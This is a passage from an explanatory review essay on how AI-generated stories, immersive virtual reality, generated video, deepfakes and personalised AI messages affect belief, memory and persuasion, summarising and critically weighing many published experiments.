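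This would apply to AI-generated dramas only if they involved people about as well as human-made ones do. Haoran Chu and Sixiao Liu tested this with written stories in three experiments, published in 2024. They took stories from earlier persuasion research and had ChatGPT write its own versions from descriptions of them. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* reports that they also varied the labels, so that some readers thought a human's story was by AI and others thought an AI's story was by a human. This let them separate the effect of the writing from that of the label.

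Whether ChatGPT or a person wrote the story made little difference. According to the abstract, which Neuroscience News reprints, ChatGPT's stories were as transporting as the human ones in two of the three experiments and less transporting in the other. They provoked less counterarguing in two experiments and a similar amount in the other. Chu told Live Science that readers who thought a story was by AI were less engaged, questioned it more, and ended up with beliefs less in line with it.

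Because the label changed while the text stayed the same, the byline result shows that an AI label can lower transportation and raise counterarguing together, although it doesn't show which caused which. The additional objections aren't necessarily better, since someone who distrusts AI may reject a sound point as readily as a weak one. The reported results don't compare strong arguments with weak ones.

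More recent AI stories seem to be better liked. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026) describes a 2026 study of 1,682 people, in which readers rated AI stories 6% higher in quality and 8% more engaging than human ones. Believing that a human had written an AI story raised its ratings by a further 3%, so the penalty for an AI byline was smaller than the advantage of the AI's writing. Engagement ratings are cruder than the Transportation Scale, and they don't measure whether readers changed their beliefs. The University of Michigan's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (2026) also reports a penalty for AI involvement, with people judging identical writing less authentic and less enjoyable when they think AI helped to produce it.

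Readers can apply this penalty only if they know or suspect that AI wrote the story. In experiments by the 2026 study's researchers, another 905 people read pairs of stories on the same theme, one by a person and one by ChatGPT, and tried to pick out the human author. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that they were right about 40% of the time in one experiment and 52% in another, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

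The man in the headset has no such difficulty, because he asked a model for the drama. He might start out less involved and more critical than someone watching an ordinary film. None of these studies shows whether that wariness would last half an hour, or through a hundred evenings of generated drama. It may also vary from person to person. In the 2026 study, people with more positive views of AI tended to rate stories labelled as AI-written more highly, and they are probably the most likely to ask a model for a drama.

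## Presence: the sense of being in a virtual place

Presence is the feeling of being in a virtual place. Headsets can give people this feeling, whereas readers of a story have to imagine being where it happens. Better equipment reliably produces more presence, and charities, advertisers and museums hope that it will make their messages more convincing. It is much less clear whether people who feel present judge those messages less well.

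### Two illusions

In 2009, the computer scientist Mel Slater divided presence into two illusions. The place illusion is the feeling of being in the place the display shows. The plausibility illusion is the feeling that the events there are really happening. People can have both illusions while knowing for certain that they are not in that place and that the events are not real.

The place illusion depends mostly on whether the display responds to the body as a real place would. If the man in the fishing town leans over the sea wall, he should see more water, and if he crouches, the wall should hide the boats. The plausibility illusion depends more on whether events respond to him and fit what he expects of a harbour. A perfectly drawn harbour where nobody looks at him might feel like a real place, but the events in it might not feel real. An advertiser would probably care more about plausibility,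 because the harbourmaster's advice will mean little to the man if he doesn't feel someone is talking to him.

Either illusion can fail partway through. *Temporal and Spatial Variations in Presence* (Garau, Friedman and colleagues, 2008) reports interviews about such "breaks in presence" with people who had spent about five minutes in a virtual bar with five virtual characters. A questionnaire at the end of a session reduces these changes to one number. If the man stopped feeling present just as the harbourmaster mentioned her annuity, his overall score could still be high, even though presence would not have helped to sell it.

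The classic demonstration of presence is a virtual pit. People in a headset walk up to the edge of a deep hole, and many of them tense up, step back or refuse to cross, although they know the laboratory floor is solid. Their hearts also tend to beat faster. Slater argues that perception and the body react to apparent danger automatically, and too quickly for the thought "this isn't real" to prevent the reaction. The illusion also persists after that thought, just as two equal lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after someone measures them.

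People who back away from a virtual pit do not come to believe that the laboratory has a hole in its floor, so their reaction does not show that virtual reality can make people believe anything. Fear of heights needs no deliberate thought, but comparing an annuity's fees does, which gives someone in a virtual harbour time to remember that somebody designed it. The pit experiment is good evidence that presence can produce real feelings about unreal things, but separate tests are needed to show whether those feelings then distort beliefs.

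Wirth (2007) gives attention and imagination a larger role than Slater does. In this theory, people build a mental model of a space from whatever cues they have, and then come to treat it as the place they are in. A good radio play could therefore produce some presence. This is consistent with an experiment in *Virtual reality versus classic presentations of mass media campaigns* (Zimmermann, Wolf and Kaspar, 2025), in which people who only heard the soundtrack of some nature films reported about as much presence as people who watched the films on television.

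### What better equipment adds

In *How immersive is enough?*, Cummings and Bailenson combined 115 effects from 83 studies and found that more immersive technology has a medium-sized effect on presence. Tracking the user's movements, showing each eye its own image and widening the field of view added more presence than most other improvements, including better pictures and sound. This supports Rosenberg's view that the brain needs consistent sensations more than detailed ones.

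It also suggests that better visuals alone will not give generated worlds much presence. Someone exploring a Genie 4 world on a laptop has a narrow view, the same image in both eyes and no head tracking. Putting the same world in a headset would probably add more presence than doubling its resolution, though it would also make inconsistencies, such as a boat changing shape, more obvious.

The link from presence to persuasion is weaker. *Present, empathetic, and persuaded* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2024) combined 25 studies that compared stories in more and less immersive media. More immersion had a strong effect on presence but only small effects on empathy and persuasion. It had no significant effect on narrative transportation, but only four studies measured that, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect.

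Other evidence on empathy is slightly more favourable. *Exploring the Impact of Immersive Media on Prosociality* covers 85 studies of how headset experiences affect responses to stigmatised or excluded groups. The overall effect was small to moderate. Headsets increased emotional empathy (sharing somebody's feelings) more than cognitive empathy (understanding their thoughts). Da and Hirzle (2026) report a similar difference in *Virtual Perspectives*, where they varied spatial presence directly. The man might therefore share the harbourmaster's relief about her savings without getting any better at working out why she keeps mentioning them.

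### Presence without much persuasion

In an experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, a large gain in presence left people's intentions almost unchanged. The researchers gave 128 people, mostly students, three Greenpeace films on plastic waste, the Arctic and the Amazon, each about three and a half minutes long. A quarter watched in a headset, with the scene all around them. The others got the same words by watching on a television, listening to the soundtrack or reading a transcript.

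| Average score | Headset | Television | Audio | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence (1 to 5) | 3.62 | 2.72 | 3.01 | 2.61 |
| Transportation (1 to 7) | 4.98 | 4.54 | 4.50 | 4.35 |
| Intention to help protect the area (1 to 7) | 5.22 | 4.89 | 4.68 | 4.82 |
| Donation to Greenpeace that seemed justified | €50.47 | €45.74 | €43.92 | €50.41 |

The headset raised presence by about 1.2 standard deviations compared with television, a very large effect. But the format had no significant overall effect on any measure of intentions or donations. Headset viewers thought Greenpeace deserved six cents more than transcript readers thought it did.

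The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect on intentions. The headset group scored about 0.35 standard deviations above the television group on intention to help, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.14 to 0.85. This interval is consistent with no effect, the small effect that Ma and colleagues found, or a large effect.

Zimmermann and colleagues emphasise an indirect effect, in which more immersive formats produced more transportation, and more transported people had stronger intentions to help. Presence was not linked to these intentions once the researchers accounted for transportation and mood. This would suggest that a headset persuades by drawing people into the story, not by making them feel that they are in the Arctic. But the researchers did not assign anyone to be transported, and they did not measure environmental attitudes beforehand in case the questions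 influenced the results. People who already cared about the environment may have found the films more involving and been more willing to help anyway.

The earlier studies that Zimmermann and colleagues review are just as mixed. Walewijns and colleagues found that headset films raised people's intentions to donate but not their actual donations. Kristofferson and colleagues found larger donations, but presence did not explain them. Breves found no difference in donations between headset and flat-screen viewers.

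### How presence might change judgment

Researchers disagree about why presence might persuade people. Breves's review of 108 articles, *Persuasive communication and spatial presence* (2023), sorts their explanations into four groups, which have different implications for how critically people evaluate a message.

Presence may affect emotion, perception and memory. A viewer who feels that he is in the harbour may be more frightened by the storm and more relieved when it passes, and he may carry that feeling over to whatever the harbourmaster recommends. He may also remember the visit more as something he did than as something he watched, and people tend to trust their own experience. This would be a problem if he later recalled the town's contented pensioners as people he had met.

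The other two groups deal with how people think about a message. Presence may change how deeply they process it, although researchers can argue for either direction. The man might be too busy looking at the scenery to think about fees, or so interested in the town that he thinks harder. He may also think as much as usual, but mostly about points in the annuity's favour.

Breves combines these ideas in a four-step model. Presence creates an illusion of direct experience. The illusion affects the viewer's emotions, involvement and sense of how credible the message is. These responses then bias the viewer's thinking, producing more thoughts in favor of the message and fewer objections to it. Finally, the biased thoughts change attitudes and intentions. Motion sickness and mental overload can interrupt the process.

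A user seems most likely to make a mistake when judging credibility. Visiting a real harbour provides some evidence about the place, because the person selling an annuity did not build it. In a virtual harbour, the seller may have chosen to make everyone there look contented. The user's feeling of being there is evidence that the equipment works well, but it is not evidence about annuities.

### Tests with good and bad arguments

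In 2021, Breves tested how people process a message when presence is high. She manipulated both the level of presence and the quality of the arguments (Amsterdam School of Communication Research [ASCoR], 2021), as the discrimination test requires.

Her results support parts of the four-step model. *Harnessing 360‐Degree Video to Prompt Users to Think Along With Pro‐Environmental Campaign* (Shin and Lee, 2024) reports that she found presence made the source of the message seem more credible, and that people with a favourable impression had fewer negative thoughts. This fits the idea of biased thinking better than the idea that people stop thinking.

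Fewer negative thoughts do not necessarily mean worse judgment, because a good argument warrants fewer objections than a bad one. It would be more worrying if presence helped weak arguments more than strong ones. Distraction could also produce that pattern, as it did in the experiments on tuition fees, but it should make strong arguments less persuasive, whereas a favourable bias should not.

Shin and Lee tested the four-step model on 60 people who watched a film about damaged coral reefs in Palau. Half wore a headset, and half watched on a flat screen and changed the view with a keyboard and mouse. Everyone then had three minutes to list their thoughts, which two coders classified as consistent or inconsistent with the film's message. The headset raised presence from 3.03 to 3.79 on a five-point scale. People who felt more present found the message more credible, those who found it more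 credible had thoughts more consistent with it, and those whose thoughts were more consistent with it had somewhat stronger intentions to act.

Each link in this chain was modest, and the effect shrinks at every step. The headset raised presence by about 0.92 standard deviations. Multiplying this by the three later coefficients gives

0.92 × 0.37 × 0.36 × 0.25 ≈ 0.03

standard deviations of intention. The calculation is crude because Shin and Lee found that the later relationships were curved. Still, a chain of four real effects can end in almost nothing. The experiment also used a single message, which was probably sound, so agreeing with it was not a sign of poor judgment.

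### The Hyperloop vote

*Virtual Reality as a Tool for Political Decision-Making?* (2022) describes a Swiss experiment with a made-up referendum on whether the state should help pay for a Hyperloop, a very fast train in a near-vacuum tube. The 179 participants, almost all students, first read a short neutral summary and divided 100 points between yes and no. They then received five arguments for the project or five against it, either as text or during a virtual ride from Zurich to Geneva, and voted again.

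On the first vote, the text and headset groups gave yes an average of 51 and 52 points. The second vote looked very different.

| Points for yes | Arguments for | Arguments against | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 53.2 | 37.0 | 16.2 |
| Headset | 64.8 | 57.6 | 7.2 |

(The 53.2 can be calculated from the other published averages.) People who took the ride and received arguments against the Hyperloop ended up more favourable to it than the headset group had been at the start. The choice of arguments made a significant difference in the text groups but not in the headset groups. This looks like evidence that the headset made people less responsive to arguments.

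Testing that conclusion requires comparing the two gaps directly. They differ by 9.0 points, and the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to 21. The headset may have more than halved people's responsiveness to the arguments, or it may not have reduced it at all. The evidence for the general increase in yes votes is much stronger.

The two formats also presented very different cases against the project. Readers of the text could read that the technology was immature and that rural areas might lose out, while passengers in the headset had to notice details such as a campaign poster, a newspaper headline about taxes and a sickness bag in the seat pocket. The researchers left out accidents for ethical reasons, so even the sceptical ride ended safely in Geneva. The comfortable journey was itself a good argument for the train, and it probably outweighed negative details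 such as the sickness bag.

Interviews with 32 participants support this reading. Everyone interviewed who read the text noticed that it gave only one side, but very few of those who took the ride did. One participant called the virtual version "a bit manipulative" and trusted the text more, but still thought the ride was cool. People who don't notice that a presentation is one-sided have failed at part of critical evaluation, even if the designers caused this by hiding the arguments in the scenery. An advertiser could do the same on purpose, for example by having the harbourmaster praise the annuity aloud while its fees appear on a noticeboard behind her.

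The comparison is also between arguments for and against a project, rather than between strong and weak arguments. A rational voter might learn more from a ride than from a leaflet, and several participants said the ride helped them imagine something unfamiliar. But nobody had built this Hyperloop, so the designers invented its comfort and punctuality.

### What people notice and remember

Headset users may also take in less of what they hear. Miguel Barreda-Ángeles and two colleagues had 37 people watch eight short news stories, four in a headset and four on a laptop. Viewers could look around by turning their heads in the headset or dragging a mouse on the laptop. The headset increased presence and emotional arousal, but people later recognised fewer snippets of the narration. Their heartbeats also suggested that they were paying less focused attention. A week later, the 22 people who answered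 a follow-up call remembered fewer specific facts from the headset stories, though the format made no clear difference to whether they remembered the topics.

Presence doesn't seem to have caused the loss. Once the researchers accounted for the format, people who felt more present recognised slightly more of the narration. The researchers suspect that headset viewers missed some of it because they were busy looking around. One of Shin and Lee's participants similarly said after the coral film, "My mind didn't stay on the voice because I got distracted."

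There is more evidence that presence can accompany better memory. In *"Being there" and remembering it*, Makowski and Sperduti questioned 244 people who had just watched *Avengers: Age of Ultron*. Those who reported more presence remembered more details of the film, though not the order of the scenes. Makowski and Sperduti think that presence helps people remember the film by directing their attention towards it. Another possible explanation is that keen fans feel more present and also know the characters better. The result might also differ in virtual reality, where viewers can turn away from the main action.

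These results separate two effects that arguments about immersive media often combine. A headset can draw attention away from a speaker, while presence may come with closer attention to whatever the person is looking at. The man in the harbour could remember the boats well and forget what the harbourmaster said about fees. He would then have trouble judging her claim, but a sales pitch that relied on the claim's details would also be less likely to work on him.

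Emotional involvement may have little effect on factual knowledge. In *Historical Time Machines Revisited*, a study in the Weizenbaum Journal, 106 people spent ten minutes in a virtual version of the house where Anne Frank hid from the Nazis. Visitors who felt more transported reported stronger emotions and agreed more with beliefs that fit the story (r = 0.24), but they did not know significantly more or fewer facts about it (r = −0.09). The link with beliefs was no different for people who opposed immigration.

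The study presents this as evidence of virtual reality's persuasive potential, which overstates the result. It had no comparison group and measured the relevant beliefs only afterwards, so people who already cared about persecution may have been more moved. There was also little room for persuasion, since visitors averaged 23.7 out of 25 for agreement with statements such as that everyone should be able to feel safe. The factual knowledge test had only three true-or-false questions, and visitors got 2.6 right on average, so it could hardly have detected a difference.

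### Novelty, sickness and repeated use

Most participants in the Hyperloop experiment had little or no experience of virtual reality, and nobody in Barreda-Ángeles and colleagues' study had watched this kind of video in a headset before. Newcomers may like a message because the device is exciting, and miss parts of it because they want to look at everything. Vettehen and colleagues found that headset viewing reduced recognition of information only among people who had never watched a video that way. The enthusiasm and the distraction may therefore both shrink with practice.

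Motion sickness can make immersive media less persuasive. In an experiment with 62 people in their own living rooms, those who watched a 360-degree commercial in a cardboard headset felt more present and rated the product more highly than those who used a laptop. But the headset increased their intentions to buy only if they felt little sickness. Studies with older headsets may therefore underestimate how persuasive more comfortable ones could be. Sickness can't explain all the findings, though, because the Hyperloop participants reported none, and it did not significantly affect memory in Barreda-Ángeles and colleagues' experiment.

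The samples are also small and mostly students, who may be unusually alert to media influence. Small experiments can miss real effects, and if journals prefer striking results, the effects published from them will tend to be too large. Presence scores may also partly reflect what participants think the researchers want to hear.

The largest gap in this research is the lack of evidence about long-term use. These experiments gave people a few minutes in a virtual place, usually once, and mostly measured their opinions immediately afterwards. The worry about generated drama is about someone who might visit the same harbour every evening for a year. He would get used to the headset and probably stop staring at the boats. He might then listen to the harbourmaster more critically, or trust her more because he had known her for months. Researchers could begin to test this by lending people headsets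 for several weeks and comparing their responses to strong and weak arguments on the first and last days.

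## Generated video compared with text and images

If a generated clip that is the same for every viewer persuades people much better than writing does, even on an ordinary screen, then generated media is a concern without headsets or personalisation. If it doesn't, most of the risk would have to come from those additions.

### An AI video and three texts

Researchers who study opinions on foreign policy often give survey participants a short written scenario and ask how their country should respond. AI video could make these scenarios more immersive. *Let's Get Reel* (posted September 2026) reports a preregistered test of this idea that compared an AI-generated video, a long text with AI-generated images, a long text alone and a short text.

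The video's effects were statistically indistinguishable from those of the plain long text and marginally weaker than those of the text with images, although the researchers had expected the video to produce the strongest feelings and the largest shifts in policy preferences. All three longer formats outperformed the short text on every measure except attentiveness.

The longer text worked about as well as the video, so comparing the video with only the short text would have made video seem more persuasive than text. The harbourmaster's story may therefore matter more to the annuity firm than showing her face. Text with images had a slight advantage, which could be due to chance or to readers setting their own pace while still having something to look at.

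The experiment leaves out video's likely advantage in attracting attention. Survey participants have a reason to finish a long text, but someone scrolling on a phone may skip it and watch a clip instead. Video could then persuade more people than text even if it has no more effect on each person who pays attention.

Other comparisons don't consistently favor one format. In *Beyond textual disinformation*, Hameleers and van der Meer (2026) gave 982 Americans false claims as text, as AI-generated still images or as real video taken out of context. The video, which needed no AI, was more credible and engaging than text for claims about the war in Ukraine, but not for claims about the missing airliner MH370. In *Sounding Trustworthy*, a study of 150 people, AI-generated political audio outperformed AI-generated video and images.

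Small studies can't settle how the formats compare. An advertising study of 20 students, with ten per format, would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were at least about 1.3 standard deviations, far larger than most effects in persuasion research.

### Believing an event and accepting a message

The best comparison of video with text predates good generated video. *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) tested 72 clips on 7,609 Americans in two experiments, one using political adverts and the other popular YouTube clips about Covid-19. For each message, people watched the clip, read a transcript that also described the important visuals, or received nothing. Those who watched or read a message then said whether they believed the event had happened, for example that Bernie Sanders had called for free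 public college. Everyone said whether they agreed with the message itself.

| Difference, in standard deviations | Political adverts | Covid-19 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event happened, video minus transcript | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Agreement with the message, video minus transcript | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Agreement with the message, transcript minus nothing | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Compared with a transcript, video made people noticeably surer that the event had happened but only slightly more likely to agree with the message. Across all the clips, video's smallest advantage in belief was larger than its largest advantage in agreement. Wittenberg and colleagues suspect that they overestimated video's persuasive advantage, because a good article is probably more convincing than a transcript.

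*Let's Get Reel* does not rule out a small advantage for generated video over text, like that of filmed video. An experiment needs about 1,600 people per format to have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.1 standard deviations.

In 2021, it was usually sensible to believe a video more than a transcript, because a false quotation was much easier to type than to film. Generated video removes much of that difference, so people who still trust video more will make more mistakes. This matters greatly for a fake clip of a bank manager announcing that the bank has run out of money, but less for the harbourmaster, because the man knows she is invented and the annuity firm doesn't need him to believe she is real.

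A video can also change people's minds even if they don't believe it. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a 2021 experiment with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Some watched a deepfake, a video that AI has altered or created to show a real person doing or saying something they never did. The American version made Nancy Pelosi seem to sympathise with the Capitol rioters. The deepfakes harmed politicians' reputations even among viewers who realised they were fake.

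*Beyond Credibility* reports a similar result from an experiment with 802 people. They rated a deepfake and a cruder fake as not very credible, but both videos still left them with a false belief, and the deepfake worsened their opinion of the politician. This suggests that asking viewers whether a video is real is a poor way to find out whether it has influenced them. The experiment compared different kinds of misleading video, so it doesn't show whether a written lie would have had as strong an effect.

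### False memories from edited pictures

AI-edited pictures can change what people remember as well as what they think. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people 24 photographs in two minutes, then had them play Pac-Man for two minutes. Everyone then saw a second set of pictures, which the researchers described as filtered versions of the first. For half of the participants, AI had changed 12 of the 24, for example by adding a military vehicle or altering a woman's expression. Some groups saw the second set as five-second AI-generated videos. All participants then answered questions about the original photographs and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

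| Second set | False memories | Confidence in false memories |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 18.9% | 4.5 |
| Videos of the original photographs | 23.7% | 4.4 |
| Edited photographs | 31.4% | 5.0 |
| Videos of the edited photographs | 38.7% | 5.4 |

People who saw videos of edited photographs had about twice as many false memories as people who saw the originals again (a difference of roughly 1.2 standard deviations). Most of this increase came from the editing. Animating the edited photographs raised the rate of false memories by another 7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But animation probably does some additional harm, because people who saw the animated versions gave significantly fewer correct answers (44% compared with 54%) and were significantly more confident in their false memories.

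The test was demanding, though, because people saw each original photograph for about five seconds, saw a nearly identical one a few minutes later, and then had to say which details came from the first. Some may simply have answered from the version they had seen most recently. The researchers did not test anyone days later, when a false memory would matter more. They also had no group that read a false description, so the results can't show whether pictures distort memory more than words do.

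People who were more sceptical of media and institutions did not have significantly fewer false memories. The higher confidence is also a concern, because people who are sure of what they saw have less reason to check it.

Press coverage has made this research seem newer than it is. *AI-Generated Content Can Plant Fake Memories, Researchers Say* (Yildirim, 2026) described the experiment in October, after one of its researchers, Pattie Maes, spoke to the Washington Post. *研究发现：AI可篡改人类记忆，植入从未发生的虚假事件* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, relayed the same Post report, which also covers a more recent experiment by Mattea Sim at Georgetown University. Sim had 331 people watch a short animation of a car hitting a pedestrian. A day or two later, they read an AI-written summary of the accident. Almost 84% of those who read an accurate summary remembered the traffic sign correctly, compared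 with about 45% of those whose summary described the wrong sign.

The gap is large, and plain text produced it after a much longer delay than the one in the photograph experiment. The gap somewhat overstates the harm, because an accurate summary would have reminded people who had forgotten the sign. A third group with no summary would show how much of the gap came from correct reminders and how much from errors.

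### Text plants false memories too

The psychologist Gillian Murphy has repeatedly compared deepfakes with text and found no reliable advantage for deepfakes. In *Deepfake false memories*, an early test with 682 people, some participants remembered invented news stories after watching deepfakes, but text, with or without a photograph, was about as effective overall.

Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2023) made the same comparison with films in *Face/Off*. They told 436 people about real and invented remakes, including an invented version of *The Matrix* starring Will Smith. Everyone read a short description of each film, and for half of the films they also saw a clip, which was a deepfake if the remake was invented. On average, 49% of people falsely remembered an invented remake.

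| Invented remake | Remembered after deepfake | Remembered after text |
|---|---|---|
| *Captain Marvel* | 75% | 70% |
| *Indiana Jones* | 42% | 44% |
| *The Matrix* | 39% | 45% |
| *The Shining* | 40% | 39% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The rates are high partly because the researchers also counted people who said they had only heard of the remake. Vaguely recalling hearing about a film is a much smaller mistake than remembering watching it.

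The participants then learned that some films were fake and rated how likely each was to be real, from 0 to 100. Clips raised the average rating of real remakes from 62 to 71 but left the average for invented ones at about 30. Once people knew to look for fakes, video helped them tell real remakes from invented ones. However, the deepfakes were amateur work from several years ago, so newer ones might be harder to spot.

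Murphy and colleagues suggest that text is good at producing false memories because readers have to imagine the scene, and may later mistake what they imagined for a memory. They cite an experiment in which misleading text led 80% of people to falsely remember a childhood balloon ride, compared with 50% for a doctored photograph.

Some evidence suggests that video has a stronger influence. Kimberley Wade and colleagues reported in 2010 that people who watched a doctored video of another participant cheating were three times as likely to sign a statement saying they had witnessed the cheating as people who were only told that the video existed. The video appeared to be direct evidence of something participants could have seen for themselves, unlike a film's casting.

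For *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream* (2025), Murphy and colleagues asked a first-year student to make deepfakes of Irish politicians with easily available tools, then tested them on 443 people. Hedrih (2025), in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, reports that 6% falsely remembered the invented scandal after reading about it, compared with 14% after an audio or video deepfake and 25% after a better deepfake from a paid service. This suggests that a deepfake's quality may matter. But the deepfakes reduced people's intention to vote for one of the two politicians but not the other, and Murphy and colleagues conclude that they were not consistently more effective than text.

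The Journal describes another Irish test that used invented stories about housing. About 23% of people falsely remembered a story after video and 22% after text. Intention to vote for the politician fell by 4% after video and 13% after text.

According to Popular Science's *Deepfake videos may be convincing enough to create false memories*, Murphy did not regard the film results as evidence of a "uniquely powerful threat", though she acknowledged that deepfakes might do more harm if they spread widely or stay in people's minds longer. Her experiments mostly tested single exposures to short fakes, so they provide little evidence about a campaign that shows people dozens of clips over a month. The 2025 review *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* included only 22 papers, which is little basis for confidence either way.

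### Visible flaws

Flaws can make people trust a generated video less. Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, tested this with an educational video about viruses. In one experiment, 365 people watched the original or a version with a synthetic face, a synthetic voice or both. When both were synthetic, credibility fell from 6.18 to 5.64 on a seven-point scale, about half a standard deviation. A synthetic face or voice alone did not lower it significantly. People learned about as much from every version.

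The lesson was equally accurate in every version, so this penalty does not reflect good judgment. In another of their experiments, a faint ghost image over the real video also reduced its credibility, from 6.2 to 5.8. Viewers seem to use picture quality as a rough cue for whether to believe what they hear. That would help them against a badly made scam, but it would also make them doubt an honest charity that filmed with a cheap camera.

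The protection will probably shrink as models improve. Wegmann and colleagues ran the experiments in 2023, using a synthetic face from a video only 256 pixels wide. Generated video in 2026 has fewer obvious faults. Viewers who have learned to look for strange hands or badly matched lips may take the absence of these faults as a sign that a clip is real.

### Distrust of real footage

People who know that video is easy to fake may start to doubt genuine recordings. Among viewers who saw Wegmann and colleagues' unaltered video, 14% thought it was altered and 39% were unsure. Hedrih reports that in the Irish deepfake experiment, 76% to 78% of participants correctly identified the invented story as fake, but 33% also said that a true story was fake.

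Distrust can extend to ordinary conversation. In *Through the Looking-Glass*, Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch (2026) ran two preregistered experiments in which 2,000 people watched videos where AI had retouched the speaker, replaced the background or substituted an avatar. These changes reduced viewers' trust in the speakers and confidence in their own judgments. Lower confidence is useful if it leads people to check a claim elsewhere, but it could also lead them to stop trying to work out what is true.

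A politician can exploit this doubt by calling a genuine recording fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel showed 182 people in Germany real footage of one of two American politicians slurring a speech, with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either apologised or falsely called the video a deepfake. Falsely calling it a deepfake raised participants' suspicion of a fake by about one point on a seven-point scale, and their ratings of the politician's leadership by about 1.2 points.

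Much of the second effect may come from the apology, which admits the misconduct. Only about a sixth of the gain in leadership ratings was linked to greater suspicion of the video. Grohmann and colleagues discuss earlier experiments by Schiff and colleagues, who compared false claims of fakery with no response. The claims helped politicians when the evidence was written, but the results for video were inconclusive. Falsely calling real footage fake can apparently work better than apologizing, but it may not work much better than not responding.

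## Personalised and adaptive persuasion

A generated clip that is the same for everyone seems to persuade only slightly better than text, if at all. A persuader might gain more by tailoring the clip to each viewer, either in advance (personalisation) or as they watch (live adaptation).

A persuader can personalise a message without adapting it to the person's reactions, or do the reverse. A letter that mentions a customer's last purchase is personalised, but its wording can't change when she frowns. A market trader who has never met a customer can still watch her face and change his pitch.

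### Personalised video adverts

Kapoor and Kumar (2025), in *Frontiers*, tested personalised generated video in a field experiment on WhatsApp. They worked with an online seller of eco-friendly products and randomly assigned its customers to one of three adverts: an AI-generated video with a script based on the customer's past purchases, an image also based on those purchases, or a generic video. The personalised video raised engagement by six to nine percentage points over the other two.

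*AI-Generated Video Ads Are Getting Personal. Are Consumers Buying It?* by Zaino describes a study of more than 21,000 people in which a personalised video advert raised clicks by 9.4 points over a personalised image and 6.5 points over a generic video. The second figure is the better estimate of what personalisation added, because both adverts were videos. The figures also imply that the generic video outperformed the personalised image by about three points, so using video may have mattered more than personalising it.

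The company's marketing staff controlled what the adverts said, and AI only produced the videos. Each customer saw just one advert, so Kapoor and Kumar can't tell how much of the gain came from the novelty of a video that mentions the customer's last purchase.

Clicks don't show that customers changed their beliefs, because some may have clicked to find out how the company had made the video. Purchases would be better evidence, but they are rare. In one experiment in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), an online retailer sent customers AI-written marketing messages. Without the messages, only 0.16% of consumers bought anything. Sales were 1.6% higher with the messages, which could have been due to chance, although the number of orders did rise significantly. Detecting a 10% increase in such a low purchase rate would take about a million people per group.

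Even a purchase need not be a mistake, since someone may buy a new bamboo toothbrush because an advert reminded him that his old one is worn out. To test judgment, Kapoor and Kumar would have had to advertise a bad product as well as a good one, and check whether personalisation helped the bad one more.

### Does tailoring an argument help?

An advert based on past purchases can show people something they are likely to want. A campaigner usually has a fixed position and can change only the arguments for it, so results from advertising may not apply to politics.

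An 81.2% increase in the odds of persuasion is often quoted as evidence that tailoring works. The figure comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated a social or political question online with either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The 81.2% compares GPT-4 with this information to a human without it, so it combines the effect of the information with the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4.

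GPT-4 without the information had 21.9% higher odds of persuading people than a human did, a difference that could be due to chance. The information therefore added

1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49

or about 49% to GPT-4's odds. The original paper called this gain statistically significant. In September 2026, an *Author Correction* by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim because of a calculation error. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.9% to 127.6%, which is consistent with no benefit at all or with more than doubled odds. A month later, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) still credited personalisation with the full 81.2%.

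*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) was much larger, with 76,977 British adults each talking about politics with one of 19 AI models. It tested three methods of personalisation. The simplest told the model what the person thought about the issue and why. The others also used nine demographic and political facts about the person, either to train the model itself or to train a second model that picked the most persuasive of several possible replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, and no method added more than 1 point in any of the paper's studies.

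Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear benefit from personalisation. In two experiments with about 3,700 Americans, GPT-4 argued against each person's view on immigration or schools. Some people read a generic message, and others read one written for them based on their earlier answers. Two other groups had a six-turn conversation with the model, which either argued directly or asked questions meant to help them persuade themselves. All four approaches shifted views by about 2.5 to 4 points on average, but none of the other three was clearly better than the generic message. The experiments could reliably detect differences of 2 points or more, so they would have missed a gain as small as the one Hackenburg and colleagues found.

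Other researchers are more optimistic about tailoring. *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion*, a review by Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz in Current Directions in Psychological Science, surveys research supporting its effectiveness. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) reports that studies commonly find individualised messages work better than generic ones. But it also reports that most of this research matched messages to a single personality trait, and that Teeny thinks too much personalisation could backfire by seeming creepy.

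*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that personalised charity appeals raised more than generic ones in one study but not in another. In both studies, appeals written for the wrong type of person did worse than generic ones. A firm that personalises an immersive drama based on a wrong guess about the viewer might likewise do worse than if it had not personalised the drama.

| | What the persuader knew | Gain over an untailored message |
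|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic and political facts | 49% higher odds, not significant |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinion and reasons, sometimes with nine further facts | 0.43 points out of 100 |
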